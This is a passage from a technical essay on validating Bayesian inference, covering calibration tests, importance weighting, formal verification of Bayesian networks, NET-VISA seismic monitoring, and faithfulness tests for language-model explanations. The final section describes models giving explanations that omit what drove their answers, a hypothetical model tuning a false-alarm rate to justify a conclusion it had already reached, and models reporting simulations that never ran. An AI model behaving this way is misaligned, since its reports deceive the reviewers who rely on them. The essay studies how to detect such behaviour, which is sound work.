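The main practical difficulty is computing time, because every simulated case needs its own run of the inference program (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025, *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*). At one minute per run, 1,000 cases would take almost 17 hours. The utility would have to run them before it started using the program.

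### A program that ignores the evidence

A program that ignores the observations and returns the prior will pass SBC. In each simulated case, the true value and the 99 draws all come from the prior, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank. Similarly, if contamination happened on one morning in 1,000, a program that put its probability at 0.001 every morning would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which mornings were contaminated.

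Bürkner and colleagues therefore recommend checking sharpness too, which means comparing how narrow the intervals are. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution and the city takes one measurement with a standard error of 1. A 95% interval from the prior extends 1.96 on either side of its centre, while one from the exact posterior extends 1.39. Both are calibrated, but the posterior interval is more informative.

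*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) discusses another remedy, ranking the values by how probable they make the observations. The true value produced the observations, so it usually explains them better than a random draw from the prior does. With the single measurement above, it does so about 70% of the time, compared with half the time against draws from the exact posterior. If the program has returned the prior, the true values will therefore rank too high.

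### Testing near the observed data

SBC averages over all the cases the prior allows, and most of them may look nothing like the one the reviewer has to judge. In the invented city, only about one simulated morning in 7,500 would have 190 alarms or more. A run of 1,000 simulated mornings would probably include none, so a program could pass the test and still be badly wrong this morning. Errors can also cancel, so the ranks may look uniform overall even if a program overestimates small amounts of a contaminant and underestimates large ones.

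Säilynoja and colleagues propose posterior SBC to deal with this. It uses the posterior from the real observations in place of the prior:

1. Draw a truth from the posterior that the program gave for the real observations.
2. Simulate a second set of observations from that truth.
3. Run the program on the real and simulated observations together.
4. Record the rank of the truth in the new posterior, repeat, and test the ranks for uniformity.

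In the city example, the water would be contaminated in 96% of the simulated truths, and each run would combine 600 readings. Ranks wouldn't be very informative because contamination is a yes-or-no question, but the reviewer could check the average of the new posteriors. Some will be higher than 0.96 and others lower, but they will average 0.96 if the program is exact.

Although drawing the truths from the program under test may seem circular, Säilynoja and colleagues argue that if either posterior is wrong, the ranks will generally not be uniform, and that a biased program is very unlikely to stay consistent as it gets more data. One exception is a program that always returns the prior. It is perfectly consistent, so it would pass posterior SBC too if the reviewer ranked only the values. The reviewer therefore still has to rank how well the values explain the observations.

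In one case study by Säilynoja and colleagues, a model of 50 groups with five observations each, ordinary SBC detected no fault even after many repetitions, while posterior SBC detected one near the observed data. For a model of predators and prey, ordinary SBC detected problems, but these disappeared in the region that the data supported. They conclude that ordinary SBC is more useful to people who develop inference software, and posterior SBC to people who use it on their own data. Most reviewers have one data set and one decision, so posterior SBC seems to suit them better.

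In posterior SBC, the program must use the real observations again along with the simulated ones. If it used only the simulated ones with the original prior, its posteriors would be pulled back towards that prior, and an exact program would fail the check. Cai and colleagues examine a different scheme that also draws its true values from the posterior, and find that it can indicate miscalibration even when the inference is exact.

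Timing is also a problem. The utility can run ordinary SBC months in advance, but posterior SBC can only start once this morning's readings are in. With a program that takes one minute per run, 200 repetitions would take more than three hours. With a neural network already trained to produce posteriors, they would take negligible computing time.

### Importance weights

If the program can calculate how probable each hypothesis makes the observations, the reviewer can check an approximate posterior without simulating anything. Suppose a fast program draws hypotheses from an approximate posterior q. Each draw h gets an importance weight

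w = P(observations | h) × P(h) / q(h)

The numerator is proportional to the exact posterior, so a draw gets a high weight if the fast program produces it too rarely and a low weight if the program produces it too often. As the number of draws increases, weighted averages approach those under the exact posterior, provided q gives some probability to every hypothesis the exact posterior allows.

The weights also indicate how good the approximation was. If it was perfect, they are all equal. If they are very unequal, a few draws determine the result. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

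effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size of 1,000 equally weighted draws is 1,000. If one draw has a weight of 999 and the other 999 draws each have a weight of 1, it is about 4. The efficiency is the effective sample size divided by the number of draws, and it is 100% for a perfect approximation.

But a high efficiency can be misleading, because the weights are calculated only for hypotheses that the program drew. In the more detailed version of the city, there are ten possible entry points, each with probability 0.07, and clean water has probability 0.30. Suppose the fast program draws clean water and three of the entry points in the right proportions but never draws the other seven. All its draws then have the same weight, so the efficiency is 100%. Yet its estimate of the probability of contamination is 0.41 instead of 0.70, so a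 city that closes the supply when contamination is more likely than not would leave it open.

The average weight estimates the evidence, which is the total probability of the observations under the model. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, give the statistical error of its logarithm as

√((1 − efficiency) / (number of draws × efficiency))

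The formula gives an error of zero when the efficiency is 100%. It does so in the example, even though the estimated evidence is only 51% of the true value. The reviewer could notice the gap only by comparing the estimate with one from another method.

The failure is almost as hard to see if the program does draw the seven missing entry points, but very rarely. Suppose they make up one draw in 1,000. The true efficiency is then about 0.4%, but there is a 61% chance that none of the seven appears in 500 draws, in which case the efficiency still looks like 100%. With 10,000 draws, about ten would come from the missing points, and their enormous weights would make the problem visible.

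When the list of hypotheses is short, the reviewer can guard against this by choosing some of the draws without the program's help. If the reviewer makes one draw in ten at random from clean water and all ten entry points, about 32 of every 500 draws will land on one of the seven missing points. Once the weights account for this change, the estimated probability of contamination returns to about 0.70 and the efficiency falls to about 25%, which is the more accurate figure. This method works less well when a hypothesis consists of many continuous quantities, because random draws then almost never land in a small region that matters.

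### Gravitational waves under time pressure

Astronomers face this kind of problem when two neutron stars merge. The merger sends out gravitational waves, ripples in space that detectors on Earth can measure. It may also produce a kilonova, a burst of light that fades within days, so telescopes have to find it quickly. Dax and colleagues cite the kilonova AT 2017gfo, which astronomers found by combining a sky map from the gravitational-wave data with the known positions of galaxies.

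The map comes from a posterior over the merger's distance and direction, the masses of the stars, and other quantities. Standard methods explore this posterior in steps, each of which depends on the one before. A neural network can do most of the computation in advance. Researchers draw many possible mergers from the prior, simulate the signal from each, and train the network to turn a signal into a posterior. When a real signal arrives, the network can quickly draw many candidate explanations.

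Researchers then use a physical model of the waves and the detector noise to calculate each candidate's likelihood, and from that its importance weight. The candidates are independent, so many processors can share this work. Dax and colleagues describe combining the network with this weighting as powerful when the network is already accurate, because the weighting corrects the remaining errors and also measures performance. Scientists can start with a fast posterior and soon find out whether they need a slower analysis.

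A low efficiency doesn't necessarily mean the sky map is wrong. Suppose a posterior has 15 independent, normally distributed quantities, and the network makes each distribution 50% too wide. The efficiency would be 83% for one quantity but only 6% for all 15, because the factors multiply. An astronomer who only needs the direction may still have a usable, if slightly vague, map. Dax and colleagues make the same point, noting that the weights are sensitive to errors in any combination of quantities, including combinations irrelevant to the question at hand.

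A missed region is more dangerous, since a telescope might never look there. The usual training method heavily penalizes a network for giving almost no probability to a value that turns out to be true, so Dax and colleagues expect such networks to cover the whole posterior in most cases. This is less reassuring for signals unlike those the network trained on. They also warn that almost every validation method can show that such a network is wrong but can't prove that it is right. When there is time, astronomers can run a slower method on the same signal to see whether it finds a region the network missed.

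### Where all these checks stop

Importance weights can only correct a posterior towards the one that the model implies. If a burst of detector noise overlaps a gravitational wave and the noise model doesn't allow for such bursts, the weights will favour the wrong explanation. The other checks have the same limitation. The proof system doesn't check the network's tables, and a certificate starts from a formula that somebody derived from those tables. SBC draws both the true values and the observations from the model.

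The invented city's 0.96 would pass all of these tests, even if a correlation of 0.1 within the cabinets made the correct probability about 0.17. SBC wouldn't detect this error, because it would simulate independent sensors and then analyze them with a program that assumes independence.

The simulator doesn't have to use the same model as the inference program. A reviewer who suspects that the cabinets make the sensors correlated can simulate mornings with that correlation and give the readings to the original program. When 190 sensors alarmed, the program would report a 0.96 probability of contamination, but only about 17% of those simulated mornings would have contaminated water. This comparison measures how large an error a suspected mistake would cause. To find a mistake that nobody suspects, the reviewer needs cases where the truth is known from a source other than the model.

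## Checking behaviour with proofs and known cases

Some knowledge about how a network should behave doesn't depend on its tables, such as general rules for how the output should respond to the observations, or records of past cases whose true answers were later established. A computer can sometimes prove that the network follows a rule for every possible set of readings.

In the invented city, an extra alarm should never lower the probability of contamination. Researchers call this property monotonicity. Nobody can test every case, because 300 yes-or-no sensors can produce about 2 × 10^90 combinations of readings, so a proof has to cover them all without listing them.

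### From a network to a diagram

Closing the supply is a yes-or-no decision, which makes a proof easier. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) shows how to turn a network with a decision threshold into an equivalent rule that contains no probabilities. In one example, a university admits an applicant if a network gives a probability of at least 0.5, based on work experience, good grades, a pass in the entrance exam, and whether this is the applicant's first attempt. Working through all 16 kinds of applicant produces a rule that anyone at the university can read and object to. The network admits anyone with both work experience and good grades. It also admits first-time applicants who passed the exam and have either work experience or good grades.

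A decision diagram stores such a rule as a flowchart. Each node tests one input and has an arrow for each possible value, and the last arrows lead to "yes" or "no". To build the diagram, a program takes the inputs in a fixed order and merges two nodes whenever the same values for the remaining inputs would always lead to the same decision from both.

Merging greatly shrinks the diagram for the city because all the sensors have the same rates, so only the number of alarms matters. The posterior exceeds one half if at least 183 sensors alarm. The diagram can stop at the 183rd alarm or the 118th silence, so it needs only 183 × 118 = 21,594 nodes. If every sensor had its own rates, far fewer nodes might merge. The general upper bound for 300 conditionally independent yes-or-no observations is around 2^150 nodes, although real diagrams can be much smaller. Shih and colleagues prove that building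 the diagram is NP-hard even for networks of this simple shape.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024), in *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, translate the diagram into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a formula true. To test a rule such as "if these conditions hold, the network says yes", they add the conditions and the answer "no" to the formula. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the rule holds for every input. Any solution it finds is a counterexample that the reviewer can examine.

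They timed the method on five published networks:

| Network | Nodes in network | Nodes in diagram | Time to build diagram | Average time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 3 | 3 | 2.0 s | 0.0003 s |
| Asia | 8 | 3 | 2.0 s | 0.0003 s |
| CHILD | 20 | 41 | 4.5 s | 0.018 s |
| ALARM | 37 | 142 | 220 s | 6.6 s |
| Win95pts | 76 | 260 | 280 s | 3.4 s |

These times are encouraging, since a utility would build the diagram once and could then use it to answer any number of questions. But even the diagram for Win95pts, a network for diagnosing printer faults, had only 17 levels, and each level tests one input. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a network with hundreds of observations.

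In a case study, Stepka and colleagues trained ten networks on a set of 10,000 credit records and wrote 11 rules describing applicants whom a bank should accept. Of the 110 combinations of network and rule, the solver proved that the rule held in 17 and found counterexamples in the other 93. Five networks violated every rule, and the best satisfied seven. In one counterexample, the best network rejected an applicant with no debt who should have been accepted under one of the rules.

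An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed these differences. The network that obeyed seven rules was correct on 72.3% of the test records, and one that obeyed none was correct on 72.4%. The 93 violations may not all have been errors. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, and when five out of six tests fail, the rules need checking as well as the networks.

To check monotonicity, the method makes three copies of the formula and raises the value of one feature from each copy to the next. The solver then looks for a case where the decision changes and then changes back. Stepka and colleagues tried this on applicants with high net worth, no debt and a good payment history, to see whether a network might accept the poor and the wealthy but reject those with average assets. Three of the ten networks failed, including the one that had obeyed the most rules. A network that rejected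 everybody would pass, so the test can't replace the rules. The procedure as printed doesn't require the applicant's other features to match across the three copies. A reviewer should check that they do, because otherwise a different feature might have caused the change.

This query is useless for a city sensor because an alarm is either on or off, so there is no third reading at which the decision could change back. The reviewer would instead use two copies with identical readings from 299 sensors. The last sensor is silent in the first copy and sounds an alarm in the second. The solver then searches for a case where the city closes the supply only in the first copy.

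### When an extra alarm should lower the probability

We don't need a solver to show that the city's present network passes the check, because changing any sensor's reading from silence to alarm adds about 0.41 to the log-odds, whatever the other sensors' readings are.

Adding a node for each cabinet would correct the double counting of dependent sensors, but it can break the rule. Suppose each cabinet has a 1% chance of a power fault that makes all ten of its sensors alarm. If nine alarm and one stays silent, there can't have been a fault, and the ten readings have a likelihood ratio of about 4.1 for contamination. If the tenth sensor alarms too, a fault becomes a good explanation and the ratio falls to about 1.5. That extra alarm could lower the posterior from 0.60 to 0.35 and keep the supply open.

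A solver would report this as a violation, even though the network is right and the rule is wrong. The proof shows only that the two disagree, so someone who knows the equipment has to decide which to correct.

A proof about decisions can also miss changes in the probability. If an extra alarm lowered the posterior from 0.4 to 0.1, the city would leave the supply open both times, so the diagram wouldn't show the drop. A city that multiplies the probability by the cost of a poisoning would need the stronger property that an extra alarm never lowers the probability.

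### Why monotonicity is hard to decide

*Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders, 2004) proves that checking either version of the property is coNP^PP-complete. The "coNP" part means that a program has to rule out every counterexample, which is a pair of observation sets where the second has higher values but a lower output. The "PP" part means that even checking one proposed counterexample can require probabilistic inference, which is itself hard. In networks with at most one path between any two nodes, inference is easy, but the search for a counterexample is still coNP-complete.

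If a small diagram exists, the answer comes quickly. Shih and colleagues cite an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of nodes. For the city's diagram, that is about 470 million steps, or a few seconds. Building the diagram is the hard part, but the utility can do that before it starts using the network.

Van der Gaag and colleagues also offer a fast method that needs no diagram but sometimes gives no answer:

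1. Mark each arrow with a plus if a higher value at its start always makes higher values at its end more likely, a minus if it always makes them less likely, and a question mark if this depends on other quantities.
2. Multiply the signs along each path from an observation to the output, so that two minuses make a plus.
3. Combine the paths. If they disagree, the result is a question mark.

A final plus or minus proves the direction of the effect, but a question mark does not determine it, because the opposing effects may still add up to a net positive or negative effect once the program uses the numbers.

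The researchers tested this method on a simplified version of a network that determines the stage of cancer of the oesophagus. Doctors expected monotonicity for 21 of the network's 23 test results. The method confirmed it for 19 of these and found violations for the other two. The violations explained why the full network, which was right for about 85% of 156 real patients, did badly on one group. The researchers already knew about these errors, so the check located the cause of a known fault. Still, two suspicious test results are much easier to investigate than a low score on some patients.

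### Questions about one case or a range of probabilities

Reviewers often have a narrower question than whether a rule holds for every input. *BayesL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2025) provides a language for such questions. A query can calculate a probability, compare it with a threshold, find the most probable explanation, or check whether the graph makes two quantities independent. It can also temporarily change a table entry. In a small network about students, one query raises the probability that a bright student gets a high grade in a difficult course to 0.9. It then checks whether students with good test scores and at least a medium grade have at least a 70% chance of a strong recommendation letter. Their probability is about 0.81, which meets the threshold.

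Nicoletti and colleagues tested BayesL on seven networks with 5 to 1,041 variables. Most queries ran quickly, and the slowest successful one took 152 seconds. On the largest network, a full version of MUNIN, exact inference ran out of memory on a query for the most probable complete explanation of a severe finding.

In the city, the independence query would be the most useful. It would show that the network treats two sensors in one cabinet as independent once contamination is known, an assumption that somebody should defend. But each probability query covers only the evidence that the reviewer names, so BayesL doesn't replace a proof about all mornings. Changing the shared false-alarm rate would also take 300 separate updates in one query.

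Probabilistic model checking is better at handling numbers shared between tables. *Automatically Finding the Right Probabilities in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2023) converts a network into a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one to the next. Each move fixes the value of one more quantity, so a question about the network becomes a question about the chance of reaching certain states. Existing programs compute these chances quickly and accept unknown probabilities, even if one unknown appears in several tables.

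An example network models pregnancy testing in cows. Before any test, a cow has an 87% chance of being pregnant. The urine test misses 36% of pregnancies, the blood test misses 27%, and each gives a false positive for 10.7% of cows that aren't pregnant. After two negative results, a cow still has a 45% chance of being pregnant. If the two miss rates are unknown but both are at most 10%, the chance after two negative results is at most 8%. A model checker can prove such a limit for the whole range of rates.

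Salmani and Katoen report that their tools can derive formulas for networks with hundreds of unknown numbers in reasonable time. Dividing the possible values into those that meet a requirement and those that don't works very well for up to ten unknown numbers. The city network has three, so a model checker could prove the earlier result that the posterior stays above one half for every shared false-alarm rate between 0.49 and 0.51.

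### Comparing probabilities with outcomes

Many of these proofs can hold for a network whose probabilities are badly wrong. For example, the city's network is monotone for every false-alarm rate below 0.6. To learn whether events given a probability of 0.96 happen 96% of the time, the reviewer has to compare the network's probabilities with what happened.

A calibration table does this by grouping past cases according to the stated probability. Calibration on simulated data tests only the inference program, but real outcomes test the model as well. Suppose the sensors in each of the city's cabinets have a correlation of 0.1, which the network ignores. Over a million mornings, 1,000 of them contaminated, the table would look roughly like this:

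| Stated probability | Average stated probability | Mornings | Contaminated | Share contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.71 | 2,550 | 155 | 6% |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.95 | 840 | 137 | 16% |
| above 0.99 | more than 0.99 | 260 | 124 | 48% |

The table exposes the overconfidence even if nobody has thought of the cabinets. Unfortunately, a million mornings is more than 2,700 years.

Gross overconfidence can be detected sooner. According to its own probabilities, the network should recommend closing the supply about once in six years. With the correlation, it would recommend closure about four times in three years, usually when the water was clean. The average stated probability of contamination on those mornings is about 0.8. If those probabilities were correct, the chance of four false alarms in a row would be only about 1 in 600. The utility would need to test the water independently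 after each recommendation. It would also need to test on some mornings when the network gives a low probability, because otherwise it would never learn about contamination that the network missed.

A scoring rule reduces the comparison to one number. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

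q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only if p = q. The best strategy is therefore to state the true probability. The logarithmic penalty also has this property, but it is larger for confident mistakes. Stating 0.999 on a clean morning gives a logarithmic penalty of 6.9, whereas the Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1.

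Scores for rare events look good even when the forecasts are worthless. A program that outputs 0.001 every morning has a Brier score of about 0.001. The city's network would have a worse score, because its false alarms alone would add about 0.002. But it would detect about 40% of contaminated mornings, while the constant forecast would detect none. A reviewer should compare the network's score with that of a simple alternative, but the choice between them also depends on how much harm false alarms and missed contamination do.

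### How many cases are enough

A reviewer may want to show that failures are rare. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the probability that it passes n independent cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.0, so p ≈ 3/n

Thirty cases without a failure put an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate, and 300 put it at about 1%. A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. One failure in n cases raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the reviewer would then need about 4,700 cases to reach the same limit. If the builders change the network in response to the failure, they need new cases to test the new version.

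Collecting 3,000 clean mornings takes about eight years, but if one morning in 1,000 is contaminated, collecting 3,000 contaminated ones would take more than 8,000 years. Even if a hundred cities with identical systems shared their records, they would need 82 years. Other industries may not offer much evidence either. Douthwaite (2018), in *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, reported that there was no published literature on deploying these networks in directly safety-critical roles.

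The utility can plant cases to make up for the shortage. An engineer takes the record of a real clean morning, changes the readings as contamination would change them, and passes the record to the network without telling the operators. Planted cases keep the real background, including any faults that cabinets share. But the engineer has to decide how contamination changes the readings, usually from the same laboratory tests that produced the 0.6. If sensors respond differently in the pipes than they did in those tests, the network will pass anyway, so 3,000 variations on one laboratory result shouldn't be counted as independent cases. Releasing a harmless tracer into a closed section of pipe would test the sensors better, though the utility could do it only occasionally.

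The reviewer also has to define failure before the test begins. Even if all its numbers are right, the city's network gives contamination a probability above one half on only about 38% of contaminated mornings, because these mornings average 180 alarms and the threshold is 183. A handful of planted cases would show that the system misses most contamination, even though the network is correctly combining weak evidence about a rare event. To catch more, the city would need better sensors, or would have to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

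### Monitoring nuclear tests

Earthquakes provide far more cases than contaminated water does. A worldwide network of stations monitors for nuclear explosions, all of which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans. Human analysts review the events that computers find. The analysts' fullest bulletin lists 1,019,870 events for 2000 to 2024, according to Ali and Alamneh, or about 112 a day. At that rate, 3,000 cases accumulate in less than four weeks.

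NET-VISA is a program that searches for the most probable set of seismic events, using arrivals reported by about 120 seismic stations. An arrival is a moment when the ground moved enough to stand out from the background, and as many as 90% of arrivals are noise. The program must determine which arrivals came from the same event and where that event happened. Its model assigns probabilities to how often events occur, how large and deep they are, and whether each station detects them. If a station should have detected an event but didn't, that counts as evidence against the event, whereas the classical methods use only the stations that reported something.

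In *NET-VISA*, Arora, Russell and Sudderth compared the program with the older automatic system in 2013, using the analysts' bulletin as the truth. The older system missed nearly a third of the events in the relevant range of magnitudes, and about half of the events it reported were spurious. On seven days of data not used in training, NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events without reporting more false ones. If the older system's usual miss rate applied on those days, NET-VISA missed about one event in eight. Arora later reported that when NET-VISA ran continuously at the treaty's data centre in Vienna, it missed between a third and a half as many events as the older system, at the same rate of false ones.

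The analysts' bulletin is an imperfect standard. Arora and colleagues found events in the data that the analysts had missed but that a more detailed bulletin for the United States included. Bondár, Arora and Le Bras also warn in *NET-VISA* that the analysts' bulletin is biased towards the older system's list, so they used an outside bulletin to evaluate NET-VISA's event locations. If a program finds a real event that the analysts' bulletin omits, the comparison counts it as a false alarm. The 60% may therefore understate the improvement, as Arora and colleagues suggest. The comparison also can't measure how many events both the program and the analysts miss, because those events affect neither score.

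The results also don't show whether NET-VISA's probabilities are well calibrated, because the researchers only counted the events it got right and wrong. A reviewer who needs the probability that a particular event was real would have to test the calibration separately.

Analysts have used NET-VISA in daily work since January 2018, alongside the older system. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023) found in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* that the analysts' bulletin listed about 4.6% more events after NET-VISA was introduced. This is good evidence that it finds real events, since a person reviewed them. Shashkin and colleagues report that by September 2025 the data centre was adding NET-VISA's events to its standard automatic lists. People still check the results because, as Ali and Alamneh note, automatic processing continues to miss valid events and to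 combine signals that don't belong together.

CTBTO (2025), the organization preparing for the treaty, describes both the data centre and the station network as operating provisionally. In November 2025, the treaty still needed nine ratifications to enter into force, and there were 307 certified monitoring facilities, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

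A large supply of cases helps with maintenance. NET-VISA is retrained every week, and experts worried that a training error could disrupt operations, so Shashkin and colleagues recently trained a version on about ten years of data instead of three months and compared the two over eight weeks. The share of events matching the analysts' bulletin rose from 0.770 to 0.780. A combined error measure, which counts a missed event about ten times as heavily as a false one, fell from 0.233 to 0.228. These gains are small and reported without a margin of error, but the test suggests that the more stable version is no worse.

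But almost all these cases are earthquakes, and the treaty is about explosions. In the version Arora and colleagues describe, 99.9% of the prior probability for an event's location follows the map of past events, and the other 0.1% is spread evenly over the Earth to allow for explosions in unexpected places. A region with no history of earthquakes may therefore start with about a thousandth of the probability it would have if all places were equally likely, which lowers the log-odds by 6.9. This makes sense for earthquakes, but the evidence for a secret test in a quiet region would have to overcome the lower prior, and a comparison based on ordinary earthquakes hardly covers such cases.

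North Korea's six announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 are too few to estimate a program's miss rate precisely. Even a program that detected all six could have a miss rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. That calculation treats the six as independent, although they all took place at one site.

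## Checking an AI system's account of its own inference

Suppose the invented city gives this morning's 300 readings to a large language model instead of its own program. The model outputs a 0.96 probability that the water is contaminated. When the reviewer asks why, it writes out a network with one node for contamination and 300 for the sensors. The reviewer has to determine whether the network supports the 0.96, and the usual checks of the observations, probabilities and arithmetic can help. The reviewer also has to determine whether the network is faithful, meaning that the model reached 0.96 by combining the evidence as the network describes.

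A network can support a conclusion that the AI system reached some other way. The city's posterior depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. A system that had settled on "contaminated" because of a worrying email in its input could afterwards enter 0.50 for that rate, and the calculation would support the conclusion it had already reached.

If the reviewer can defend every number in the network, the city can act on it without trusting the model, so it hardly matters for the current decision whether the model's account of its reasoning is faithful. Faithfulness does matter if the city wants to rely on the model's later answers without repeating all the checks, or if the reviewer can't defend every number and is partly trusting whatever led the model to choose them.

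*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't. The city's network would be incomplete if it left out the email's influence, and unsound if it cited 200 sensors that the model had ignored.

### The observation-removal test

The reviewer can test faithfulness without seeing inside the model:

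1. Give the model the original readings several times, each time in a new session, and convert its answers to log-odds.
2. Remove or reverse one observation, and calculate how far the written network says the log-odds should move.
3. Give the model the changed readings the same number of times, with the request otherwise identical.
4. Compare the average shift in its answers with the calculated one.

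The new sessions must not contain the network, because the model could then simply calculate with it.

In the city example, changing one alarm to a silence should lower the log-odds by 0.41, and leaving the alarm out should lower them by 0.18. These shifts are hard to see at a posterior of 0.96, because reversing one alarm only lowers the answer to 0.94 and a model may round to whole percentages. The network predicts the same log-odds shifts whatever the other sensors do, so the reviewer can instead start from a hypothetical morning with 183 alarms, where reversing one should lower the answer from 0.59 to 0.49.

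Language models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If the log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the reviewer needs 50 runs of each version to measure the shift with a standard error of 0.1. Reversing ten alarms at once takes fewer runs because the predicted shift is larger. The network predicts a shift of 4.05, which would take this morning's answer from 0.96 to 0.30. If the model's answer fell only to 0.90, its log-odds would have moved by about a quarter of the predicted amount.

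A mismatch can have causes other than the observation that the reviewer changed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which criticizes existing tests of faithfulness, points out that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. The reviewer therefore needs controls, such as listing the sensors in a different order or deleting the email, which should make no difference according to the network. If deleting the email lowers the answer, the network is incomplete.

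### What a match shows

A match for one sensor shows that the model's answer responds to that sensor by the right amount, at least near this set of readings. It doesn't test the prior, which cancels out when the reviewer subtracts one log-odds from another. The email could therefore add 2 to the log-odds even if every sensor test matches.

Testing one observation at a time also misses interactions. Suppose the model gives less weight to alarms from the same cabinet, although the network it wrote treats all the sensors as independent. Reversing ten alarms in one cabinet would then probably shift the model's answer less than reversing ten in different cabinets, but the written network predicts a shift of 4.05 in both cases. Similarly, a reviewer of the three-node network who tested the valve entry only when chlorine had not dropped would never see that entry explain away a drop.

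Even a match on every combination would not prove that the model used the network. The model could get the same answer for any set of 300 readings by counting the alarms, subtracting 182.14 and multiplying by 0.41. For most purposes this wouldn't matter, because the network would still predict the model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses roughly this standard, proposing that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. It argues that models' explanations do help, a more favourable view than most of this research takes. A written network suits the standard unusually well because it predicts a number for every input.

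Tests on real explanations have given mixed results. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from the material behind a language model's forecasts. Across 1,303 removals, the change in the forecast was only weakly related to the change in the written reasoning (rank correlation 0.215). The forecast moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, and in 107 of those the reasoning didn't change at all. Each probability was an average of only three answers, so some of these movements may have been due to chance. The experiment also measured whether the text changed, which is a looser test than comparing a shift with a number calculated in advance.

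*Walk the Talk?* (2025) removed facts from medical questions and compared each fact's effect on the answer with the importance the explanation gave it. Removing the fact that a patient was alert and oriented changed the treatment preferred by Anthropic's Claude from cognitive-behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the patient's mental status had one of the largest effects on the answer, but the model's explanations seldom mentioned it. These models are old now, so the results are better evidence that such gaps occur than of how common they are today.

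*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* uses removal to improve explanations as well as test them. Its method removes influences that the explanation doesn't mention and keeps those it does, and explanations became more faithful on two datasets. In the city example, the reviewer could delete everything from the input except the readings and facts used in the network, then ask the AI system again.

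### How well language models combine evidence

The written network is more likely to be faithful if the model can combine evidence as Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured this in five families of models that had received only their initial training on text. Larger and more capable models updated more consistently. But in an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis gave it a probability of only 0.51 after seeing new evidence. Bayes' rule gave 0.74 from the same prior and evidence.

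In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tracked seven models as evidence arrived piece by piece. In the simplest task, a model saw up to 100 flips of a biased coin and gave the probability of heads on the next one. Starting from a uniform prior, the exact answer after t flips with h heads is (1 + h)/(2 + t), so 75 heads in 100 flips should give about 0.745. The smaller models' answers were often too close to 0.5, and the larger models' answers were often too close to 0 or 1. In another task, larger models got better at inferring a film viewer's type, but didn't reliably use this to predict the viewer's next rating.

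Newer models are much better at Bayesian inference when they can reason at length before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, so that no model could have memorized the answers. They gave each model the prior, all the other probabilities and the experimental results, and compared its posterior with the exact one. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the newer models were almost exact, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

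In a harder version, no formula gave the posterior. The models identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and some reported results from simulations that never took place. When Filbry and colleagues let Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro run Python code, it wrote a sound simulation and came close to the correct posterior. A description of a simulation doesn't show that it was run, so a reviewer should ask for the code and the record of its execution, and rerun the code.

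These results are impressive, but six experiments are far fewer than 300 readings. The models also received every probability they needed, so the test checks only whether the calculation follows from the numbers. A city's model would first have to find or guess the 0.6 and the 0.5.

Filbry and colleagues also looked for inconsistent probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.5 for two mutually exclusive outcomes. Someone who buys bets on both outcomes at those prices pays 1.10 and can never get back more than 1. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every model broke each rule of probability in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of scenarios and Google's smaller Gemma 4 in only one of 30. This is another reason to run the removal test in separate sessions, because a model that can see its earlier answer may adjust the next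 one to fit.

Consistent probabilities don't guarantee consistent decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats the two as separate properties. A model could give a probability of 0.96 and still advise the city to leave the supply open. If the city will follow the model's advice, the reviewer should record both the advice and the probability in each run of the removal test.

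### Letting ordinary software do the inference

Another way to make the network faithful is to take the final calculation away from the language model. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, proposed a method that works roughly as follows:

1. The language model lists factors that could affect a decision, with the possible values of each.
2. It rates 128 random combinations of values on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
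3. A program turns these ratings into numbers and finds the probability for each factor value that best reproduces them.
4. The language model decides which factor values a particular case implies, and the program calculates the answer.

If p1, ..., pn are the probabilities of an outcome given each factor value alone, the program combines them by the formula

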